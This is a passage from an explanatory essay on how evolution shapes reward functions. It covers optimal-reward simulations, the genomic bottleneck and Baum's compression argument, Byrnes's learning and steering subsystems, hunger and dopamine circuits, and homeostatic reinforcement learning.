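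Useful judgement did evolve, but learning reliably helped in only one of the three worlds. There, after 200 generations, one type of agent averaged 0.58 if it learned and 0.44 if its behaviour was entirely innate. In the easiest world the innate version did slightly better, with 0.69 against 0.60, because learners lost fitness while they were still making mistakes. Batali and Grundy explain the difference by how each problem divides into parts. In the world where learning helped, it was fairly easy to judge which states were good and to learn where each action led, but harder to go straight from a state to the best action. The sweetness example has the same structure, because the animal has one simple thing to value and learns from experience how to get it.

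The evolved judgements were inaccurate in useful ways. One agent's judging network gave a high score to state 14, which was worth nothing. From state 12, two of the four actions led to a state worth −1 and none led to a good one. Because of the inflated score, the agent learned to go from state 12 to state 14 and so avoid the harm. If this happens in animals, an innate drive may not match the real value of things even in the environment where it evolved.

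Over many generations, behaviour that the agents had once needed to learn also became partly innate. The results from these three tiny worlds show that a learner with evolved rewards isn't always better than an animal that inherits the right behaviour, though we can't tell from them how common any of this is in nature.

### Would an unlimited learner need proxies?

Learners in these simulations do better with proxy rewards than with fitness as the reward because their abilities are limited. Feedback about fitness comes late or rarely, the learner may die before it can use that feedback, and it may be unable to work out the consequences of its actions.

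Jonathan Sorg, a student of Singh and Lewis, examined these limits one at a time. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) is about engineers choosing rewards for machines, but the formula is essentially the same, with the engineer's goal in place of fitness.

To study short lives, Sorg built a world with worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm was worth 0.04 and eating a fish was worth 1, but a learner had to carry a worm to the pond to catch a fish. Learning this took about 12,000 steps. For lives of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function gave a high reward for worms and a heavy penalty for fish, the opposite of their real worth, because a learner had time to learn to fish but not enough time left to benefit from it. For longer lives, the best reward function penalised eating worms, which stopped the learner from eating its bait. Learners with the best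 rewards took up fishing in lives of 26,000 steps, while those rewarded in line with the real values did so only in lives of about 40,000.

A longer life doesn't help with every limit. Singh and colleagues and Sorg both used a world in which a worm hides at the end of one of three corridors. When the learner eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The learner can plan any number of steps ahead, but it sees the worm only when it reaches it and does not remember which corridors it has just checked. When rewarded only for eating, it gets stuck going back to the same place. In 10,000 steps it ate about 1 worm on average, while a learner that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function gave some weight to eating and much more to doing things the learner had not done recently. With that reward function, the learner ate about 409 worms.

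Sorg then compared this forgetful learner with one that kept track of where the worm could still be. The second learner, rewarded only for eating, ate about 115 worms per 1,000 steps. The forgetful one, given the best reward, ate about 75. Rewarding novelty made up for much of the missing memory, but not all.

In another test the worm was visible, and Sorg varied how many steps ahead the learner could plan. With no planning, it moved at random whatever the reward. With a few steps of planning, it did much better with the best reward function than with a reward for eating. Once it could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere, the advantage disappeared.

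So the gap does close for an unlimited learner, as Sorg also argues in general. Sorg defines an unlimited learner as one that responds to every possible history in the best way for the goal, so no change of reward could improve it. This is true almost by definition, and we can't learn from it how close to unlimited a learner has to be. Looking eight steps ahead was enough in a world of nine squares, but an ancestor deciding whom to befriend would have had to look decades ahead.

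The economists Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about human preferences. As Singh and colleagues quote them, an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best with the goal "maximize the expected number of your descendants". An agent without that understanding does better if it values eating and sex for themselves. Sorg recounts their example of people who still fear a snake after hearing that it is harmless. The fear is useful because people sometimes misidentify snakes, and a mistake may kill them before they can learn from it.

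This also helps explain why some couples stop at two children even though they know they could have more. If human rewards evolved to suit ancestors who could rarely tell how a meal or a friendship would affect their number of grandchildren, descendants who can tell would still have those rewards.

### What the framework takes for granted

The formula needs a fitness function, a range of environments and a set of possible reward functions. In the simulations, researchers supplied all three.

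*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) is mainly about where goals come from. It responds to Abel and colleagues, who in 2024 criticised three assumptions of reinforcement learning. The first is that researchers can describe the environment carefully and say little about what an agent is. The second is that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. The third is that a single number can express every goal, which is a separate problem.

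Some theories derive reward from the body's need to keep quantities such as temperature within safe limits. Hamidi and Deacon point out that evolution set those limits, so these theories don't explain where goals originally came from. Evolution needs things that copy themselves with variations, and these rarely arise on their own. Hamidi and Deacon therefore look for the origin of goals in the physics of how life began. Explaining why people get thirsty doesn't require going back that far, but this origin matters more for the question of what would make a machine's goals its own.

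They also object to treating evolution as the pursuit of a fixed score. Species find new ways of living, alter their surroundings and change by chance as well as by selection. Singh and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by saying they need only some reward functions to be better than others, and don't need evolution to find the best. But the environments in their formula are still fixed. Other animals are a large part of a social animal's environment, and they are evolving too. How much a liking for status helps someone reproduce, for example, may depend on how many rivals share it.

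The set of possible reward functions raises a more practical problem. In the worm world, the researchers gave the learner a record of how long ago it had last tried each action, and the search only had to decide how much weight to put on it. It is unclear where an animal would get such a signal. Belikov (2026) goes through the candidate definitions of curiosity in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* and shows that it is hard to write one that works everywhere. A learner rewarded for being surprised can get stuck watching random noise, which it can never learn to predict. A learner rewarded for controlling what happens next may spend its life flipping a switch that has many settings, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy".

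Belikov doubts that a better formula for curiosity would solve the problem, and thinks animals avoid it because they run out of energy. Belikov proposes testing this in a world of predators and prey, where a creature low on energy moves weakly and erratically. Food restores its energy but brings no reward. In Hungry-Thirsty and the worm world, the best reward functions always rewarded eating. If Belikov's creatures kept themselves fed only out of curiosity and a liking for control, a separate reward for food would be less necessary than those simulations suggest.

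## How much of the brain's design the genome can hold

A child can inherit a reward only if something in the fertilised egg leads the child's brain to grow the right circuits. That something is mostly the genome, the egg's DNA, which is far too small to contain a list of the brain's connections.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair can take one of four forms, which two bits can record, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits. This is 775 megabytes, roughly the capacity of a compact disc.

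An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion) ≈ 36.3 bits, so a list that went through the neurons in order and named the target of each synapse would need about 3.6 quadrillion bits, or 450 terabytes. That is nearly 590,000 times as much as the genome can hold. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, did the same calculation with rounder numbers and called the genome at least a million times too small, though his numbers give about 600,000.

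The figures are uncertain, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Nobody has counted every synapse in a human brain, and the true number could be several times higher or lower. The list would be shorter if neurons connected only to their nearest million neighbours, but each target would still take 20 bits, and the list would be over 300,000 times the genome's capacity. *Lost in translation* allows one bit per synapse, too little to specify where it leads, and even that comes to about 16,000 times the genome's capacity. The 775 megabytes is an upper limit on what the genome can hold about the brain, since the same DNA also has to build the liver and the immune system.

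Some animals' genomes would have room for a full list of their neurons' wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so listing its wiring takes less than 60,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million bits.

### Rules that grow a brain

There are vastly more ways to wire 86 billion neurons than there are possible genomes of 6.2 billion bits, so almost none of those wirings has a genome that would specify it exactly. But a rule can specify a wiring with some regularity without listing every connection. For example, listing the connections in a grid of a million neurons, each connected to its four nearest neighbours, would take about 80 million bits. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" takes one line, and the same line would work for a trillion neurons.

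*Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum, 2008) describes how the parts of a limb develop in response to one another. In an embryo, the bones grow first, muscle cells attach to whatever bones are there, nerves grow towards the muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells that are short of oxygen. The genome therefore doesn't have to specify each part separately, as an engineer might, and a mutation that lengthens the bone doesn't need matching mutations for everything else.

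Rules like these leave many details open. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome to the compressed description inside a neural network that has learned from pictures of horses and can draw new ones without copying any particular horse. Similarly, genetically identical animals differ even when they grow up in almost identical conditions. Chance and experience determine the details of a brain's wiring that the rules don't.

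### Baum's argument from shortness

In *What Is Thought?*, Eric Baum uses the genome's small size to explain why minds cope with new situations. NASA's *What is Thought?* (2004), the abstract of a lecture Baum gave on the book, calls the genome "the compact source code" and the brain its executable, the version of a program that runs.

Baum's argument starts from Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. A short program that fits many observations has probably captured a real pattern, so it should fit new observations too. As Palermo recounts in *Book Review* (2020), Baum thought that evolution had produced about 10³⁵ creatures on the way to humans, and that the program in human DNA is only about 80 million bits long, or 10 megabytes. A program that short could not record what to do in every situation those creatures met. Baum concludes that it exploits the world's underlying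 structure, and that this is why the minds it builds can generalise.

The step from shortness to generalisation has a sound mathematical basis. Consider the puzzle 2, 4, 6, 8. A straight line through these points gives 10 next, but Zador points out that a curve with five adjustable numbers also fits them and might give 42. With so many curves to choose from, some will fit by luck. The same goes for programs. Call a program bad if it fails in at least a fraction *ε* of cases. Its chance of passing *m* independent tests is at most (1 − *ε*)ᵐ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than *n* bits, so:

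chance that any bad program this short passes every test < 2ⁿ(1 − *ε*)ᵐ

For programs of 80 million bits and a failure rate of 1%, the right-hand side falls below 1 after about 5.5 billion tests. Each additional thousand tests divides it by more than 20,000. Longer programs need proportionally more tests.

This formula does not include the amount of computation, which matters only for finding the program. Palermo nevertheless attributes the mind's generality to the genome being short compared with the computation that produced it. A short program is trustworthy because of the number of tests it has passed, and the lives of ancestors were poor tests. Relatives faced similar conditions, so their lives weren't independent tests, and many animals with good genes died through bad luck. Palermo also doubts that evolution had a fixed set of data to fit, or that anyone can say whether humans or ants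 are the fitter organism. The formula also covers only new cases of the same kind as the old ones, so a short genome does not protect against a mismatch between ancestral and new conditions.

The human genome is about average in size for a mammal, so a short genome can't explain what is special about people. In a lecture abstract, Baum attributes most of the difference between human and ape minds to knowledge that people have accumulated through language.

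In a review that shares the title of Baum's book, *What Is Thought?*, the philosopher Aarre Laakso objected to Baum's claim that meaning comes from compression. WinZip compresses files, but nobody thinks it understands them. Baum could answer that a Zip file only has to unpack into the original, whereas a genome has to produce behaviour that works in the world. That helps explain why the mind generalises, but it doesn't show that generalising amounts to understanding.

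A short program may also be too slow to be useful. The physicist Steve Hsu (2009), in *Eric Baum*, points out that the basic laws of physics fit on a sheet of paper but are little help in designing a jet. Natural selection had to produce programs that were fast as well as short, and Occam's razor doesn't address speed.

A program can also generalise without being short. Large neural networks generalise despite having enormous numbers of adjustable connections, although Baum warned that a system that can add knowledge too easily will memorise examples instead. One explanation, from Goldblum's *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, is that these networks are biased towards simple patterns. Even before training, networks with random connections favour simple sequences over complex ones. *General Evolvable Brains*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that a brain could also become general by having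 a very large collection of mental modules, with little overall structure, that can be combined in many ways.

### Is a short genome a short program?

A short file can have a large effect if the machine that reads it already has most of the instructions needed. For example, one line of text can open a spreadsheet, but only on a computer with a spreadsheet program installed.

A living cell reads the genome. Mitchell and Cheney describe how the egg supplies the proteins that begin to read the DNA, along with packaging that exposes some stretches and hides others. As the embryo grows, each new type of cell reads different parts of the DNA. Much of the rest of development results from physical forces that fold the proteins and pull on the membranes, and the DNA doesn't have to encode those forces.

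If we count all this as part of the program, the program is much longer than the genome, but this weakens Baum's argument less than it might seem. In the formula, 2ⁿ is the number of alternatives the tests could select from. Physics was the same for every genome, so it adds nothing to *n*. The egg's proteins and packaging add little because the previous generation's DNA directed their production, as Mitchell and Cheney note.

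The environment is a bigger problem, because the genome's length limits the complexity of what a person is born with, including her ways of learning, but not the complexity of what she learns later. An engineer who diagnoses an unfamiliar boiler draws on what she has learned from other boilers, manuals and colleagues, so the genome's length can't by itself explain why her diagnosis is right.

The human genome is only 775 megabytes, but it is hard to interpret. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026), the way a cell uses its genes seems to involve some and perhaps much of the rest of the genome. The sequence is publicly available, but nobody can work out from it how to build a brain.

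### A small network that generates a large one

Zador called the limit on how much information a genome can pass between generations a "genomic bottleneck" and suggested that it might be an advantage. A genome too small to specify the brain's wiring in detail can pass on only general wiring rules, which are more likely to work in new circumstances. In support, Zador noted that the marbled lungfish's genome is over 40 times larger than ours, so human DNA could have been longer. This is weak evidence, because most of the extra DNA in such giant genomes is repeated sequence.

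Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea with two artificial neural networks. The large one did a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and the small one served as its genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label of ten binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecules that mark the surfaces of real neurons. The small network used the labels of two neurons to calculate how strongly to connect them. Repeating this for every pair produced the whole large network.

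To find a good "genome", the researchers trained the large network briefly on the task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. The small network's output became the large network's starting connections for the next round. For the digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times. They then measured how well the large network performed with the generated connections, before any further training.

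| Task | Compression | Score before learning | Score of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on each task. For the digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, while the small one had 1,973 at the lower compression and 613 at the higher. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, the score fell to the level of guessing, so the small network had captured where the connections belonged and not just their typical strengths.

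Compression sometimes improved behaviour. Ordinary networks often learned to move a simulated cheetah forward by making it tumble or slide on its back. Networks generated after a 4.9-fold compression made it run normally from the first attempt. When the researchers increased gravity by half, these networks also adapted faster than ordinary ones trained under normal gravity.

Other results were less encouraging for Zador's suggestion. The generated networks started with a higher score on photographs than random ones but, to the researchers' surprise, learned no faster. A "genome" for digits slightly slowed down learning to recognise clothes. A "genome" for photographs did help with house numbers, about as much as copying every connection from a trained network.

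These compressions are far smaller than the several hundred thousandfold compression that a human brain would need. Larger networks might allow more compression, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label, though harder tasks may also need a larger "genome". The training also differed from natural selection because what the large network learned was used to change its "genome", which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. Their experiments show that a compact set of rules can encode a skill, but not how natural selection would find those rules.

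Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues later extended the method to networks with memory in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026). They built networks from repeated modules and used a small network to generate the connections between them. The tasks involved remembering increasingly long strings of binary digits. The number of adjustable parameters stayed nearly constant as the strings grew, whereas training the connections directly required more parameters for each extra digit. When the modules were small, the generated connections also tolerated random disturbance better.

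### How much of the brain is innate?

Very different divisions of labour between genes and learning would fit into 775 megabytes, so the arithmetic can't settle how much is innate.

Tooby and Cosmides hold that the mind contains a great many specialised programs. The best evidence for this kind of view comes from skills that animals have without learning them from their parents. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and Zador reports that pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. In humans the strongest candidate is language. Baum points out that children whose parents speak a pidgin, a makeshift mixture of languages, turn it into a full language, while adults don't. Laakso objects that linguists do not agree that people evolved specifically to learn language. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer,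 also has quite similar wiring in the areas for sight and hearing, which counts against a great many separate designs. Researchers infer many of the programs proposed for humans, such as the cheat-detector that Lloyd criticised, from behaviour that learning might also explain.

Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate and that learning adjusts circuits that already work. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. A child would have to ask a question every second for about a year to get as many labelled examples as one image-recognition system used. Innate circuits can also prepare an animal for particular kinds of learning. Rats have neurons that fire when the animal is in particular places. Together these neurons form a map that emerges when pups first explore outside the nest, though each rat has to learn its own surroundings. Monkeys that have never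 seen a face prefer faces when they first see them.

The main weakness of this view is that many of its examples are animals that grow up fast. Zador accepts that humans are an outlier and perhaps spend more time learning than any other animal. If innate wiring prepares the brain to learn, it should also speed up learning, but it did not in the photograph experiment.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a brain, argues that over 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that its signals become useful to the animal only through learning. Byrnes calls these parts, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, the learning subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which sets rewards and reflexes and works from birth. Byrnes considers the learning subsystem's learning rules and large-scale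 wiring innate, so he doesn't regard it as a blank slate.

Similarity across the cortex is good evidence for this view, since a single way of learning could produce both sight and hearing if it received different signals. Some developmental researchers also conclude that the cortex does not control a newborn's movements. If so, a baby's earliest skills must come from elsewhere. The hypothalamus and brainstem also have a greater variety of cell types than the cortex, which is consistent with this view.

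The best evidence against Byrnes is that some of these areas seem to work before they have had much chance to learn. In animals that have never seen anything, neurons in the visual cortex already respond to edges at particular angles. Byrnes could reply that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina train the cortex before the eyes open, and blocking those waves does disrupt its development. The rat pups are harder to explain. Their map is in the hippocampus and forms on their first trip out of the nest, so they would have to have learned enough inside the nest to form it.

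Zador's "mostly innate" and Byrnes's "over 90% from scratch" conflict less than they seem to. Zador counts behaviours, many of them in insects and other short-lived animals, while Byrnes measures human brain volume. A circuit that repeats millions of times takes up a lot of space but needs few instructions. Byrnes can also accept that the colt's walking is innate and attribute it to the brainstem. They do disagree about whether a newborn's cortex already contains useful circuits.

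If Byrnes is right, there is another reason why people did not evolve a desire for as many descendants as possible. The neurons that represent the idea of a descendant take on that role only through learning, and they may differ from person to person, so genes could not wire a reward to them in advance as they could to a sweet taste, which the brainstem can detect from birth.

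## The brain circuits that decide what is rewarding

People want sweet things, a drink when they are thirsty, company when they are lonely, and the good opinion of a colleague they met last month. The brain has to mark each of these as good before it can learn how to get it. Neuroscientists know a fair amount about how this works for hunger, at least in mice, but much less about how it works for a colleague's good opinion.

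### From an empty stomach to a meal

Hunger begins with a change in hormone levels in the blood. After some hours without food, an animal has more ghrelin, which comes mainly from the stomach, and less leptin and insulin, which signal that the body has energy to spare. These hormones act on AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus named after a protein they release. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* explains that ghrelin makes the neurons more active, while the fall in leptin and insulin weakens the signals that normally inhibit them.

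Stimulating AgRP neurons makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. When researchers silence them, according to *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, mice stop eating and can starve. But *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* notes that mice ate less in only some of the studies that destroyed these neurons in adults, so other circuits can probably make up for some of their loss.

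Several groups recorded AgRP neurons in awake mice and found that they go quiet within seconds of the mouse seeing or smelling food, often before the first bite. Researchers had thought the neurons kept firing until a meal restored the hormones to their usual levels. The finding raised the question of why, if these neurons drive eating, a mouse eats a whole meal while they are silent.

In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) stimulated these neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food in the cage, stopped, and then put food in. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after a night without food. Even one minute of stimulation raised the amount they ate from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and the effect levelled off at about half an hour. The effect persisted when the food came half an hour after stimulation ended. Given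 two levers, the mice pressed the food lever an average of 223 times and the inactive lever 28 times. Stimulating the neurons therefore causes some change that lasts for tens of minutes and makes food more rewarding. The same procedure with thirst neurons had no effect on later drinking, so the brain doesn't handle every bodily need in this way.

Part of that change involves dopamine, a chemical messenger important in learning and motivation. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Stimulating AgRP neurons did not raise the general level of dopamine, but it made mice release much more than usual when food appeared and reduced their response to cocaine. Silencing the neurons in hungry mice made the response to food far smaller.

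AgRP neurons influence the dopamine neurons only indirectly. They release neuropeptide Y, which quiets certain cells elsewhere in the hypothalamus. The dopamine neurons then receive about half as many inhibitory signals, by a route researchers have not fully traced, so they respond more readily when food appears.

Bacharach and colleagues stimulated AgRP neurons in mice and silenced the animals' dopamine neurons at different times. Silencing them for the first five minutes after food appeared made the mice eat less over the next half hour, but silencing them between the tenth and fifteenth minutes made no difference. In another test, the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons only when a mouse approached the food. The mice approached as often as before but ate much less.

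The AgRP neurons then stay quiet after the meal only if signals from the gut follow. There is evidence that activity in these neurons is unpleasant, but they have mostly fallen silent before the mouse starts to eat, so relief from their firing can hardly reward each bite. Bacharach and colleagues suggest that hunger is unpleasant in itself and also makes food more rewarding. In people, fasting also strengthens the brain's response to food, though nobody has tested the effect of switching human hunger neurons on and off.

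### Reward as a step towards a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned the link between need and reward into a rule. The body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to a preferred level, the set point. Keramati and Gutkin define the reward from an event as the amount by which it brings the body closer to that level:

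*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

Here *H* is the body's current state, *K* is the change the event makes to it, and *D* is the distance from the set point. Suppose a meal supplies 3 units of energy.

| Before the meal | After the meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units short | 1 unit short | 4 − 1 = +3 |
| 2 units short | 1 unit over | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| At the set point | 3 units over | 0 − 3 = −3 |

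The same meal rewards a hungry animal and punishes a sated one.

If *D* is plain distance, a snack of 1 unit is worth exactly 1 to any animal that is at least 1 unit short, however hungry it is. Real rats work harder for food the longer they have gone without it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a more general formula:

*D* = (|*x*₁|ⁿ + |*x*₂|ⁿ + …)¹ᐟᵐ

Each *x* is the distance of one quantity, such as energy or water, from its set point. If *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, *D* for an animal that lacks only food is the square of its shortfall. The snack is worth 16 − 9 = 7 to an animal that is 4 units short, and 4 − 1 = 3 to one that is 2 units short. Thirst also makes food less attractive. Two units of food are worth 4 to an animal that is short only of those 2 units. If it is also 3 units short of water, the same food is worth only √97 − √81, or about 0.85.

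An animal rewarded for reducing hunger does worse if it starves itself to enjoy eating afterwards, because animals value later rewards less than immediate ones. Under the simple rule, going from the set point to 4 units short gives a reward of −4, and eating its way back gives +4, so the total would be zero if delay made no difference. If a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, the total is −4 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.4, and the animal does better to stay at the set point. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, as long as an animal discounts the future, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps its body closest to the set point over time.

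Keramati and Gutkin's rule also covers precautions an animal takes against changes that haven't happened yet. Alcohol lowers body temperature. In one experiment, researchers gave animals the same cue before each daily injection of alcohol, and over eight days their temperature fell less and less. On the ninth day the animals got the cue but no alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated learner that followed the rule did the same, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the set point.

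Reducing a need can't be all there is to reward, however. Animals will work for saccharin, which has no calories, but food delivered straight into a vein does not reward them. In a study of thirsty animals, pressing a key delivered water either to the mouth or directly to the stomach. Only the animals that got it by mouth learned to press, though both routes quenched thirst equally well. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain estimates a drink's effect on the body from taste and smell, before the effect occurs, and calculates the reward from that estimate. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because it tastes like sugar. So even the reward for reducing hunger relies on a proxy, a taste that used to go along with calories.

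Keramati and Gutkin's rule doesn't explain why mice that were already full kept eating sugar. The rule makes food rewarding when it brings the body closer to a set point, so a full animal should find a sugary food worse the more energy its taste signals, because eating it would overshoot by more. A separate opioid circuit kept the mice eating, so the reward has to include a liking for sugar as a separate term. Curiosity is even harder to fit in, because it is unclear what its set point would be. The rule is best read as an account of the drives that keep the body in working order, where it has been useful. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, for example, applies it to how dopamine responses to salt depend on whether an animal is short of salt.

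### Dopamine and surprise

A reward is of little use unless the animal learns from it. The most influential theory of how it does so says that dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. The formula comes from reinforcement learning:

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)

*V* is the value function's estimate for a situation. The discount factor *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The difference *δ* is the reward prediction error. A positive *δ* means things have turned out better than expected, so the learner raises its estimate for the situation it has just left, and it lowers that estimate when *δ* is negative.

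Suppose that a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1, and take *γ* as 1 for simplicity.

| Event | *r* | *V*(next) | *V*(now) | *δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives, before any learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Light comes on, after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in macaques behave almost exactly as in the last column. According to Dudhabhate and Costa's *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026), between 55% and 80% of the neurons fired more when juice came as a surprise or when a cue announced it. They did not react to juice the monkey fully expected, and fired less when expected juice did not come.

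The second row of the table matters most for a long-lived animal. The light brings no juice, yet it produces a positive error, which can teach the monkey about whatever came before the light. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes this as comparing estimates at neighbouring moments. If the estimate jumps, and the jump was predictable, the moments before it should have had a higher value. This lets an animal connect a reward to something it did much earlier without remembering the whole sequence.

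Later experiments showed that dopamine causes learning. Once rats know that one cue predicts food, they learn almost nothing about a second cue presented with it, because they already expect the food. When researchers activated the rats' dopamine neurons during such a task, the rats did learn about the second cue.

Some findings are still hard to explain with the theory. Dopamine neurons that connect to different parts of the brain behave differently, and many don't signal prediction errors. Dudhabhate and Costa say that the prediction-error signal is clearest in neurons that run from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, the same pathway that hunger affects. Even there, dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects, although the standard formula predicts that it won't. One proposed fix is to let the estimated value rise more and more steeply as the reward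 gets closer, which would produce small positive errors throughout the approach. Some researchers think the climb reflects motivation.

A more serious challenge came from Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They taught thirsty mice that a tone predicted sugar water, leaving about one minute between a reward and the next tone for some mice and about ten minutes for others. If mice learn from each prediction error, those that get many more pairings in the same time should learn much sooner. But the mice with one-minute gaps needed 94 pairings on average, while those with ten-minute gaps needed about 9, so both groups took about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone showed the same pattern, appearing after about 36 pairings in the first group and 4 in the second. The result also held for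 unpleasant events, as mice that received electric shocks a third as often needed a third as many to learn.

Supporters of the standard formula can set a different learning rate for each group, but the formula doesn't explain why the rate should rise in proportion to the gap between rewards. Burke and colleagues think that the brain learns by looking back from each reward to what came before it, and that it learns more from each reward when rewards are rare.

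This dispute is about how the brain learns from a reward, and it may lead to a large revision of the formula. But both sides start with sugar water that a thirsty mouse already finds rewarding, and neither explains why.

### Circuits that learn and circuits that steer

Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem models the world, makes plans and predicts their outcomes. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, determines what is rewarding and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other teaching signals. In Byrnes's account, differences in these signals explain why a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to win friends, even though their cortices learn in much the same way.

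Hunger shows how the steering and learning subsystems work together. AgRP neurons and the dopamine neurons of the midbrain belong to the steering subsystem, and the nucleus accumbens, which receives the dopamine, belongs to the learning subsystem. When Bacharach and colleagues stimulated AgRP neurons in mice and gave them chocolate-flavoured pellets for the first time, the dopamine response was modest. It was much larger the second time. The mice had to learn that these pellets were food, even though the hunger itself required no learning.

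The steering subsystem needs its own senses because it can't rely on neurons in the cortex that take on their roles only through experience. For vision it has the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that reacts to simple patterns. Mice run from a dark shape that grows quickly overhead, which in the wild is often a bird. A mouse that had to learn this response by trial and error would probably be killed before it could learn.

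The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both the steering subsystem and the learning subsystem, and fruit flies have something similar. Byrnes therefore rejects the view that the steering subsystem is an animal brain with a reasoning human brain on top. The steering subsystem's drives, in Byrnes's account, include compassion and curiosity as well as hunger. When someone goes on hunger strike for a cause, innate drives underlie both their hunger and their concern for the cause, though it takes a lot of learning to have the idea of a cause.

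### What the variety of neurons shows

If the steering subsystem contains many separate drives and reflexes, we might expect it to need many kinds of cell. Chen and Macosko argue that it does in their February 2026 review, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. They draw on recent atlases of the mouse brain, in which researchers sorted millions of cells by their active genes and found thousands of types. The greatest variety was deep inside the brain, in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum, although many neuroscientists had expected to find it in the cortex. The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum contain far more neurons, but these are mostly of the same types from one area to the next.

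Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law:

number of types = *c* × (number of neurons)ᵃ

They say the exponent *a* is below 1 in the learning subsystem, so types increase more slowly than neurons, and above 1 in the steering subsystem, so types increase faster. With invented exponents of 0.5 and 1.5, for example, a region with four times as many neurons as another would have twice as many types in the learning subsystem and eight times as many in the steering subsystem.

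One explanation is that the learning subsystem grows by repetition, so a bigger cortex mostly needs more copies of the same small circuit. This would help explain how the cortex of human ancestors could expand so fast, since the expansion didn't require new kinds of parts. Reflexes and drives can't share a circuit so easily. For example, swallowing requires a circuit that contracts dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinates them with breathing so that food does not end up in the lungs, and that circuit would not help with an itch.

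The atlases are good evidence that these deep regions contain a great deal of inherited, specialised structure, but they don't show how many drives there are. Swallowing, for example, is a fixed pattern of behaviour that uses several kinds of neuron but isn't a drive, and Chen and Macosko think there are hundreds of such patterns. A region could therefore have a thousand cell types and only a handful of drives. Two cells with different active genes may also do the same work. It is also unclear how the thalamus fits in, because it is among the most varied regions but Chen and Macosko list it in neither subsystem. Finally, the atlases are of mouse brains, so they can't show what people care about.

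Stimulating the brain gives more direct evidence about drives. By activating particular groups of cells, researchers have made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous, and in one case apparently reproduced the experience of social isolation. Chen and Macosko also cite patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. So activity in these regions can be enough to trigger a complex emotion. But the patients were adults with decades of experience, and stimulation can't show which part of the feeling was innate.

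Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for helping with the writing, so their review is not an independent endorsement of the theory. The cell counts, however, come from atlases made for other purposes.

### A reward for something evolution never met

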